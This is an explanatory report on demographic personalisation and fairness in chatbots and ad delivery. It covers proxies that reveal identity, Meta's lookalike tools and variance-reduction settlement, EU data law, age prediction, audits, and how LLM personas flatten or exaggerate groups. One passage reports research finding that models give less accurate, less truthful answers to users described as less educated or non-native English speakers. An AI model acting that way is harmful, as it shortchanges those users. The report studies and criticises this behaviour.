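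If 30% of women and 40% of men who ask this question wanted to raise money from investors, the best guess for either a man or a woman would be that they didn't. The user's stated goal to expand quickly is much more informative than her gender. A chatbot that discussed investors only with men would fail the 30% of women who wanted that information and give it to the 60% of men who didn't.

A higher average score is not enough to show that an attribute predicts what individuals want. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) reports that demographic profiles made five of seven models more accurate on average at matching people's values, but did so by moving replies towards those of a typical member of the group. It recommends also measuring how well a system preserves differences between individuals.

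Whether a user wants the chatbot to use her gender depends on the request. If she writes that she is a woman because she wants to hear about grants for female founders, ignoring her gender would make the answer worse. But if she mentioned it months ago while asking about clothes, and the chatbot still has it stored in Memory, she may not want it used now. Participants in PRISM-X rated demographics as a fairly acceptable source for personalisation in general, but that isn't permission to use gender in a particular answer. The chatbot can ask when it isn't clear what she wants.

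A developer can test whether using an attribute such as gender affects access by keeping the question and goals the same, changing only the user's gender, and comparing the replies. A warmer tone may do little harm, but a missing source of funding or a lower suggested salary could cost a woman money. Tonneau and colleagues showed that the developer should repeat the comparison with several cues, including names and real conversations.

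Giving some users less accurate answers fails this test, whatever their preferences. *Safer for Whom?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Poole-Dayan and colleagues placed descriptions of users before factual questions. The models gave less accurate and less truthful answers to users described as less educated, less fluent in English or from outside the United States. Someone with limited English may want simpler wording, but has no reason to want more mistakes.

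University recommendations are a harder case, because using a student's identity can add options as well as remove them. A student who says she is Black may be glad to learn about historically Black universities. But if the chatbot suggests them in place of the universities it would otherwise have suggested, she loses options because of her race. If it adds them to the list and explains why, she can consider both kinds and tell it which she prefers.

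## Removing group labels: how behaviour brings identity back

A developer could try to prevent demographic steering by giving the system users' past behaviour but not their age, gender or race. Two people with the same history would then get the same treatment, whatever group they belong to. But groups often behave differently on average, so a long record of someone's behaviour can reveal the withheld attributes. Researchers call a variable a *proxy* if it carries information about a group without naming it.

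### What a record reveals

In *Predicting user demographics based on interest analysis*, Shafiloo, Kaedi and Pourmiri (2021) tried to guess people's gender and age from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. They described each of 6,040 users by the kinds of films that person had rated, including the share in each of 18 genres and the typical amount of violence or swearing. These features don't include the scores people gave.

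The best of five models identified gender correctly 80% of the time. Always guessing "man" would have been right about 72% of the time, because that is the share of users who are men. The model's weighted F-measure, which accounts for both missed members of each group and people wrongly labelled as members, was 0.78, compared with about 0.60 for always guessing "man". Age was harder to predict. With seven age brackets, the best model was right 41% of the time, not far above the 35% from always guessing the largest bracket.

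Shafiloo and colleagues suggest that services could use such guesses to personalise. A guess based on someone's ratings can only help a service apply what it knows about other members of the group, because it adds no information about that person beyond the ratings themselves.

Facebook likes reveal more about group identity. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013), Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel used the likes of about 58,000 volunteers. Their models distinguished men from women with an AUC of 0.93, Black from white Americans with 0.95, and gay from straight men with 0.88. The last figure means that the model scores a randomly chosen gay man above a randomly chosen straight man 88% of the time. The share of men labelled gay who are actually gay can be lower, because there are many more straight men for the model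 to misclassify.

Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked pages that were explicitly about being gay, so deleting those pages would have done little to hide who was gay. Like Shiller's analysis of web browsing, the models combined many weak clues. Suppose 60% of women and 40% of men like a certain page. Guessing gender from that page alone is right 60% of the time if the groups are equal in size. With 25 such pages, going with the majority is right about 85% of the time, and with 101 pages about 98%, as long as the clues are independent. Real likes are correlated, so accuracy rises more slowly, but a developer still can't hide people's gender or sexuality by removing a few obvious proxies.

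### Lookalike audiences without the labels

Facebook's advertising tools have provided a large test of removing group labels. Its Lookalike Audiences tool takes a list of people from an advertiser, such as existing customers, and finds other users who resemble them. In 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued Facebook for letting landlords and estate agents exclude protected groups from seeing housing ads. Under a 2019 settlement, Facebook made a version of Lookalike Audiences for housing, job and credit ads, called Special Ad Audiences. It ignored age, gender, relationship status, religious and political views, school and zip code, and matched people on their online behaviour.

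Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, compared an ordinary tool for building ad audiences with a version that doesn't use demographic inputs. They uploaded lists of 10,000 people from public voter records, had each tool build an audience from the same list, and paid to show both audiences the same ad for Google's search engine. When everyone on the list was a woman, women made up 96.1% of the people who saw the ad through the ordinary tool and 91.2% through the other. With a list of men, both audiences were over 95% male. The results for age were similar.

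Facebook doesn't report the race of the people who see an ad, so the researchers used voter lists. They started with 10,000 Black or white voters from North Carolina, then estimated how many people from much larger lists of Black and white voters each tool had added to its audience.

| Starting list | Tool | Share of Black voters included | Share of white voters included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% |
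| Black voters | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White voters | Lookalike | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White voters | Special Ad | 10.4% | 35.8% |

In this run, removing the demographic fields didn't narrow the racial gap. When the researchers repeated the test with 20 other lists for each race, the new tool's gap was slightly smaller. Most people in these audiences were not on the voter lists, so the audiences' overall racial mix is unknown.

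Sapiezynski and colleagues also tested how an employer might advertise jobs to people resembling its current staff, using Facebook's employees as the starting list. Men made up 88% of those who saw the ad, compared with 54% when the list consisted of random Americans. The researchers don't think Facebook built the tool incorrectly, since a tool that looks for people who behave like a mostly male workforce will find mostly men.

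### Who ends up seeing an ad

Group differences can appear even when the advertiser chooses a broad audience. Facebook automatically auctions each ad space, considering both how much the advertiser will pay and how likely the person is to respond. It predicts that response partly from the person's past behaviour.

In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) ran job ads with identical targeting and found large differences in who saw them. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for jobs at taxi companies.

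Viewers' reactions to the ads could have caused these differences, so the researchers tested whether Facebook also steered ads before it had any reactions to learn from. They made stereotypically male and female pictures over 98% transparent, so people saw only a blank white square. Facebook still delivered the ads differently depending on the hidden picture. Its software had apparently classified the images and predicted who would be interested.

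Budget also affected who saw an ad. Ali and colleagues ran the same ad with different budgets, and its audience ranged from over 55% men at very low budgets to under 45% men at high ones. Other advertisers were presumably bidding more for women, so a low-budget campaign lost more of those auctions. An advertiser could therefore reach fewer women without using gender or predicting what women want.

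### A correction that needs to know people's groups

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, over its housing ads and settled the case at the same time. Meta denied wrongdoing and paid a $115,054 penalty, the legal maximum. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required Meta to stop offering lookalike tools for housing ads, including Special Ad Audiences. According to Cormican's *Updating Special Ad Audiences for housing, employment, credit advertisers* (2022), Meta also chose to withdraw Special Ad Audiences for job and credit ads.

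Meta also had to build a Variance Reduction System, which compares the people who see an ad with the people who could have seen it:

1. Among users who fit the advertiser's targeting, the system estimates what share of all recent ad views went to each group. This is the eligible share.
2. It measures what share of this ad's views went to each group, called the delivered share.
3. It calculates the "variance", which here means the share of views that would have to move between groups for the two to match:

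   variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible share − delivered share|

4. It raises or lowers the ad's bids for later viewers to bring the two closer together.

If men and women each account for half of the eligible views, but 40% of the ad's views go to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%. Under the settlement's targets, 91.7% of housing ads with at least 1,000 views had to have a variance of no more than 10% by gender, and 81.0% had to meet the same limit by race.

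Meta can't calculate any of this without group data. Users report their own gender, but Meta has to estimate race from surnames and zip codes. It removed zip codes from lookalike matching partly to avoid discrimination, but now needs them to check whether discrimination is occurring.

Meta (2023) explains that the part of the system that adjusts bids never receives an individual's gender or race. It gets noisy totals for the ad and a numerical summary of the person who might see it next. But if an ad has reached too few women, raising the bid helps only when the next viewer is likely to be a woman, so the summary presumably has to act as a proxy for gender, in this case to reduce a group difference.

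### What the correction achieved

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested the system with 36 pairs of identical ads, labelling one ad in each pair as a housing ad to trigger the correction. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10% without the correction and below 10% with it. Gender needed less correction because the variance was already under 5% in 15 of 18 pairs.

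The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them by averaging the results of the corrected ads. The corrected ads may therefore look closer to the target than they were. Still, ads for golf and for a hair product aimed at Black women reached similar audiences, which would be very unlikely without some correction.

On average, the corrected ads also reached 9.8% fewer people and cost 12% more per thousand people reached. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, both groups saw the ad less. Lawyers call this *levelling down*, because it narrows a gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other. But Imana and colleagues found that a simpler method, based on splitting an ad's budget, reached more people in every group.

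Meta also applied the correction less strongly where the settlement didn't require it. The hair product ad's audience was 60% to 65% Black with no correction, about 43% when the ad was labelled as housing, and 55% to 60% when it was labelled as a job or credit ad.

The settlement also counts views rather than people, a weakness Ebadolahi (2025) points out in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*. If 100 men see a job ad once each and one woman sees it 100 times, men and women have equal shares of the views. Ebadolahi also objects that the system doesn't consider what users want, and recommends asking them which housing, job and credit ads they would like to see. Matching the eligible audience may give a group fairer access but still show the ad to the wrong members of that group.

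Court oversight of the settlement was to last only until 27 June 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies, shows that Meta still had special rules for housing ads in August. Those rules don't show whether Meta still uses the Variance Reduction System, or how strictly it applies the system without a court-enforced target.

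### Different outcomes and unequal accuracy

Meta's system addresses differences in *outcomes* between groups, such as whether men and women see the same housing ads. Some differences are fair. If women watch more romantic comedies because they like them, a streaming service has no reason to equalise the recommendations. But access to jobs and housing matters even to people whose past clicks don't suggest an interest in either.

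Predictions may also be less accurate for some groups. This can happen when a group includes many new users or many people with unusual tastes, whose preferences are harder to predict. Sapiezynski and colleagues note that a model built to minimise its total error tends to fit the majority better than a minority.

In this invented example, a service has 900 users in group A, most with long histories, and 100 in group B, most of whom are new. The service predicts which of two replies each user would prefer.

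| Basis for prediction | Correct for A | Correct for B | Correct overall | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group averages | 60% | 58% | 59.8% | 2 points |
| Individual history | 80% | 62% | 78.2% | 18 points |

History predicts better than group averages for both groups, but it widens the accuracy gap between them from 2 points to 18. Going back to group averages would shrink the gap by making predictions worse for everybody. It would be better to improve predictions for group B, perhaps by asking new users to choose between a few sample replies. The problem is hard to see in the overall figure because B makes up only a tenth of the users. If accuracy for B had fallen to 50%, overall accuracy would still be 77%.

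Equal accuracy across groups doesn't guarantee equal outcomes, or the reverse. A job site could predict clicks equally well for men and women and still show engineering jobs mostly to men, because more men clicked on them in the past. It could also show those jobs to as many women as men but choose the women badly, so that few of them want the work.

### What European law treats as group data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to data revealing ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, health or sexual orientation, among other things. Companies may not process these *special categories* of data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Age and gender aren't special categories, but the ordinary rules on personal data still cover them.

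Data can still count as sensitive under EU law after a group label is removed. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that sensitive data includes information that reveals a sensitive fact indirectly, in a case where the name of someone's partner could disclose their sexual orientation. In 2024 it similarly ruled that an online order for medicines sold only in pharmacies counts as health data, even when no prescription is needed. A chatbot company that infers a user's religion from past conversations therefore can't avoid the rules just because the user never stated it.

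The Digital Services Act bars online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, from showing people ads based on profiling that uses special-category data, even with consent. It also bars them from using profiling to target ads at users they know with reasonable certainty to be minors. The largest platforms must offer at least one version of each recommendation system that isn't based on profiling.

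These rules treat advertising more strictly than recommendations. A large video platform may recommend films based on someone's viewing history, as long as it offers an alternative. It is less clear how the advertising ban applies to a profile that doesn't include religion but sorts users closely along religious lines. The Act's platform rules don't automatically cover private conversations with a chatbot, but the GDPR applies to any personal data in them.

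### Guessing a user's age in ChatGPT

Sometimes a company deliberately infers a demographic fact from behaviour. In January 2026 OpenAI began introducing age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans, with the EU due to follow. The system estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as how long the account has existed, when the person is usually active, how they use ChatGPT over time and what age they have stated.

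Users the system classifies as under 18 get additional restrictions, for example on graphic violence and on sexual or romantic role-play. OpenAI applies the same restrictions when it isn't confident about someone's age. Adults the system misclassifies can restore full access by verifying their age, for instance with a selfie, through Persona, an outside identity-checking company.

This approach favours protecting minors over avoiding mistakes about adults. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are minors, and the system flags 90% of the minors and 5% of the adults. It would restrict 90 minors and 45 adults, so a third of the restricted users would be adults, and it would miss ten minors. A lower threshold would catch more of those ten but require more adults to prove their age.

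The system may make more mistakes about some groups than others. A new account gives it little evidence of the user's age, and an adult student who asks for homework help late at night may look like a teenager. Adults mistaken for teenagers have to give an outside company more sensitive information than a date of birth, or accept a more limited chatbot. To check whether error rates differ between groups, OpenAI would need to know the true ages and group memberships of at least a sample of users.

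### Group data for audits

Group data can therefore be a poor guide to what one person wants and still be necessary for checking how a system treats people. *Much Ado About Gender* (Pinney, Raj and colleagues, 2023) describes examples of both uses. In Beijing, Kentucky Fried Chicken and the technology company Baidu scanned customers' faces and recommended meals partly by apparent gender and age. The system might offer a young man a crispy chicken burger, and a woman in her fifties porridge and soybean milk. Spotify used artists' gender to audit its music recommendations and found that they contained a slightly higher share of female artists than the music that listeners chose for themselves.

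An audit can miss poor treatment of people who don't fit its categories. Pinney and colleagues found that most research on search and recommendation systems that uses gender divides people into men and women. Meta's system does the same and excludes views by people whose gender is unknown, so it could meet every target while treating non-binary users badly.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk AI systems process sensitive "special-category" data to detect and correct bias, but only with safeguards and when other data wouldn't be enough.

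A chatbot developer could compare how well the chatbot's replies suit each group, without inferring sensitive facts about all its users, by asking volunteers for their demographics and keeping the answers out of the chatbot's prompts. The developer would need to choose the volunteers carefully and include enough people from small groups. PRISM's simulated panels showed that the make-up of a sample can change which model seems best. In the invented example, with 100 volunteers from group B, the measured accuracy of 62% would have a margin of error of nearly 10 points. To get a more precise figure, the developer would have to recruit more members of group B than their share of users would provide, which means asking people about their group before the audit begins.

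## Prompting a model to speak for a group: the variation that is lost

Recruiting enough members of a small group takes time and money, so some researchers and companies instead prompt a language model to answer as a member of the group. A chatbot does something similar when it infers what a user wants from the user's group. In both cases, the model tends to give the group's most typical answer, which hides the views of members who disagree.

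Suppose 60% of group A want a chatbot to recommend what they should do and 40% want it to set out both sides. In group B, which is the same size, the percentages are reversed. The table compares these people with a model that always gives the majority answer of the group it speaks for.

| | Group A wanting a recommendation | Group B wanting a recommendation | Gap | Both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
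| Real people | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 50% |
| Model | 100% | 0% | 100 points | 50% |

The model is right about 60% of the people in each group, which is the best possible score from the group label alone. But it leaves out the answer that the other 40% of each group gave, and it turns a 20-point gap between the groups into a 100-point one. Group membership explains 4% of the variance in the real answers but all of the variance in the model's answers. The overall average stays the same, so checking it alone would not reveal these errors.

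This is an extreme case of *flattening*, which means representing a group as more uniform than it is. The same behaviour can also hide a difference between groups. If 60% of one group and 80% of the other wanted a recommendation, the model would represent everyone in both groups as wanting one, which would erase the 20-point difference.

### Why models give the typical answer

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) attribute this loss of variation to how models learn from text. They argue that because training rewards a model for giving a high probability to the words that actually come next, it learns to produce likely answers at the expense of less common ones.

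That can't be the whole explanation. Models are usually trained to minimise log loss, which is lowest when their probabilities match the real proportions. For group A, probabilities of 60% and 40% give an average loss of 0.97 bits, while 99% and 1% give 2.67 bits. A model that learned perfectly from group A's answers would therefore reproduce the disagreement.

Later training probably removes more of the variation. Developers often tune a model on people's choices between replies, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that people favour the more typical reply even when both are equally correct. Tuning on those choices therefore reduces variety. Training on example answers has no such bias, and can make a model's output either too uniform or too varied. *SimBench* (2025), which compares models with people on 20 datasets, finds that training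 models to follow instructions improves their predictions on questions where people agree and worsens them where people are divided.

The result also depends on what the model is asked to do. As with the simulated Democrats in the opinion polls, the majority answer is a reasonable guess about one person, but repeating it for a thousand people makes a poor survey because it hides the differences among them.

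### Flat groups and outsiders' views

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson compared four models from 2023, including GPT-4, with 3,200 people in the United States. They chose 16 identities based on race, gender, race and gender combined, age, and disability. For each identity, 100 members of the group answered for themselves and 100 outsiders answered as they thought a member would. The researchers also told each model to speak from the perspective of, for example, a Black woman living in America, and collected 100 answers to each question.

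All the questions called for written answers. Some asked what it is like to have the identity in American society, others asked about political issues such as immigration, and the rest involved tasks such as judging whether a comment is toxic. The researchers used four measures of variety. One counted the unusual words and phrases in each answer, two measured how far apart the answers were in meaning, and one counted how many points on a five-point scale the answers covered.

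The models' answers varied less than people's on nearly every measure and for nearly every identity. The 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 typically covered only three points on the five-point scale. Part of that result could be because people placed their own answers on the scale, while GPT-3.5 placed the models' answers, but the measures based on the text also showed less variety. For instance, when the models spoke as non-binary people, they often described the difficulty of having their pronouns ignored. Real non-binary participants wrote about more varied experiences, and one used both "he" and "they".

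The models' answers also often resembled the outsiders' imitations more than what members said about themselves. The researchers made 24 comparisons per identity on the question about life in America, using six measures for each of the four models. The answers were significantly closer to outsiders' in 23 comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. GPT-4's answer about immigration, written as someone with impaired vision, included not being able to fully see pictures of crowds at the border as part of its explanation.

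The researchers suggest that this happens because people rarely state their own identity when they write. Text that contains "a blind person" is often written by someone who isn't blind. The effect varied with the task and didn't appear when the models judged comments or rephrased complaints. For many identities, members and outsiders also gave fairly similar answers, so it may make little practical difference which group a model's answers are closer to.

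They tried three remedies:

- *Names instead of labels.* Telling a model that it was "Darnell Pierre" often brought its answers closer to those of real Black men than telling it that it was a Black man. Names helped less for white men and women.
- *More randomness.* Raising a model's *temperature* makes it choose less likely words more often. GPT-4 wrote nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.
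- *Personas without demographics.* When the aim was only to collect a wide range of ideas, random personal details, such as owning a cat called George, usually produced at least as much variety as race or gender did.

Somewhat newer models still produced stereotyped self-descriptions. In a later study described by Penn State, more than 1,500 personas created with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 used stereotyped language more than real people with similar characteristics did.

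### Measuring caricature

Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, had already proposed a way to measure *caricature*, which they define as a portrayal that makes a group recognisable by exaggerating its distinctive traits. Their method needs no human answers:

1. GPT-4 writes 100 online comments on a topic as a member of a group.
2. It also writes comments on that topic as an unspecified "person", and comments as a member of the group with no topic given.
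3. A classifier tries to distinguish the group member's comments on the topic from the unspecified person's. If it can't, there is no caricature.
4. Software places the group member's comments on a scale. A score of 0 means they resemble the unspecified person's comments on the topic, and 1 means they resemble what the group member writes about nothing in particular.

A high score therefore means that the response discusses identity in place of the subject. When GPT-4 commented on computers and electronics as a non-binary person, it wrote mainly about identity and activism.

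Of the 15 personas, the non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas scored highest for caricature in the online comments. Broad topics such as health produced more caricature than specific ones such as overcoming a fear of driving, perhaps because a broad topic gives the model less to write about apart from the persona. A chatbot user who mentions her religion and asks a vague question may also get a caricatured answer.

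A low score doesn't show that a portrayal is accurate, because the method compares GPT-4's output only with other GPT-4 output. GPT-4's portrayals of women scored low, yet some of the comments it wrote as a woman were stereotypical, praising a new vacuum cleaner.

### Adding survey answers about retirement

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson gave their models little more than a group label. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* tests whether more information about each person restores the missing variety. In one experiment, each agent represented an American respondent to the 2004 General Social Survey and answered four sets of questions about retirement on seven-point scales. Some agents had only seven demographic facts about the respondent, while others also had about 465 of the respondent's survey answers. Each cell gives the figure for demographics alone, then the figure with survey answers.

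| Subject | Standard deviation of scores | Variety of answers (maximum 1.95) | Agents per distinct set of answers | Similarity within age and gender groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking about the future | 0.52, 0.61 | 1.10, 1.42 | 1.8, 1.1 | 0.07, 0.04 |
| Knowledge of financial planning | 0.74, 0.90 | 1.28, 1.43 | 1.6, 1.4 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Tolerance of financial risk | 0.84, 0.68 | 1.41, 1.29 | 1.6, 1.6 | 0.10, 0.02 |
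| Retirement saving | 1.03, 1.23 | 1.51, 1.63 | 1.9, 1.7 | 0.17, 0.06 |

Entropy, the measure of variety, is zero when all agents give the same answer and highest when they use all seven answers equally often. Survey answers increased variety on every subject except risk. They also made agents of the same age and gender less alike on all four subjects.

More varied answers aren't necessarily more realistic, and the researchers had no human answers to these questions for comparison. In another experiment, they had answers from 5,461 people over 50 in France, Germany and Spain. For each of 15 questions, they calculated the share of the agents' answers that would have to change to match the real distribution. This share averaged 42% when the agents were given only demographics and 28% when they were also given survey answers.

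Survey answers brought the distribution closer on 12 of the 15 questions. The largest gain was on how often people need help reading medical instructions, where the mismatch fell from 64% to 15%. The match did not improve on whether people's memory had changed, whether they had recently felt depressed, or how satisfied they were with life.

Both kinds of agent also made far fewer mistakes than people did. When asked what €2,000 becomes after two years at 10% interest, the demographic agents almost always gave the correct answer, €2,420, and the agents with survey answers made a few more errors. Someone using these agents to test a leaflet about pensions would overestimate how many readers could follow the arithmetic.

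The researchers used a fairly small model, Qwen3 14B, because privacy rules kept the European data off outside servers. A stronger model might make better use of the survey answers, though it might make even fewer arithmetic mistakes.

### Exaggerated gaps and missing ones

Real models also exaggerate differences between groups, as in the invented example where 20 points became 100. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models demographic details about people, including political views for Americans, and compared the models' answers with real answers from two large surveys. Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically made gaps between groups 2.3 times too large on the American survey and 2.5 times too large on the international one. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' real answers about confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the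 models' answers.

Newer models still do this. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, tested GPT-6.1 Sol on an American survey about issues such as climate and taxes. The model made the gap between Democrats and Republicans 2.2 times too large, and opinions within each party varied less than half as much as they should have.

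Wang, Shan and Ku found the opposite error in tests with Pew and international survey data, where models made groups look more alike than they are. The models preserved differences in circumstances, such as savings and debts, but shrank or reversed differences in attitudes to government and inequality. Part of the reason may be that the models were also given eight of each person's earlier answers, and that the researchers used the probability of every option instead of a single choice. So a developer can't correct for flattening by shrinking every group difference by a fixed amount.

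### Estimating averages

A defender of these simulations could reply that many survey users don't need to know what any individual thinks. A company that wants to know roughly how many customers would like shorter replies needs only a good average. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson themselves accept some such uses, including pilot studies that supplement work with real people.

The evidence partly supports this reply. When Chen and colleagues asked the models for the probability of each answer instead of a single answer, the distributions came close to the real ones on the American survey. But in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), simulated citizens missed the real group percentages by an average of 29 points. Two simulated people of the same sex, age, education and region chose the same pair of options 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for real people.

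Even when the model gets the distribution of answers right, it may be no better at predicting individuals. On the American survey, Sonnet's most probable answer was correct for 58.9% of people. A table of the most common answer among real people with similar demographics did equally well. On the international survey, Sonnet scored 27.7% and the table scored 38.8%.

The European retirement data show that a predictor can also be good at telling people apart and bad at reproducing their spread. These are the results for one question, people's chances of working full-time after 63:

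| Predictor | Correlation with people's own answers | Mismatch with the real distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with demographics | 0.08 | 49% |
| Agents with survey answers | 0.28 | 33% |
| Random forest trained on other people's answers | 0.44 | 60% |

The random forest was best at identifying who expected to keep working, but its predictions had the least realistic spread. Accuracy for individuals and accuracy for the group therefore need separate tests.

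### The right spread for the wrong people

Bang and colleagues show that adding randomness, the easiest way to restore variety, is a poor substitute for real disagreement. They tried higher temperatures, invented life stories and instructions not to follow a party line. With these remedies, the simulated people's answers from one model, Qwen3.8-27B, were only 33% to 59% as consistent from one occasion to the next as real people's answers ten days apart.

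Their alternative randomly assigns each simulated person lasting traits: a level of interest in politics, priorities among six values, and issues on which the person departs from their party. It then adjusts the answers to match published totals for each party. When the researchers compared methods at nearly human levels of consistency, this one best reproduced how opinions on different issues go together, in all six combinations of model and survey.

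That improves simulations of a population. But the program draws these differences at random, without using anything the real person has said. A simulated Republican might consistently disagree with the party on climate, while the real Republican with the same demographics disagrees with it on taxes.

The same problem arises in group A. Suppose a developer randomly picks 40 of its 100 members and has the chatbot always set out both sides for them, while the other 60 always get a recommendation. The percentages are now exactly right, and each person is treated consistently. But as with random guessing in the opinion polls, the chatbot would suit only 52 people on average, eight fewer than if it had given everyone a recommendation. The errors would cancel out in a survey, but here the other 48 people would keep getting the wrong kind of reply.
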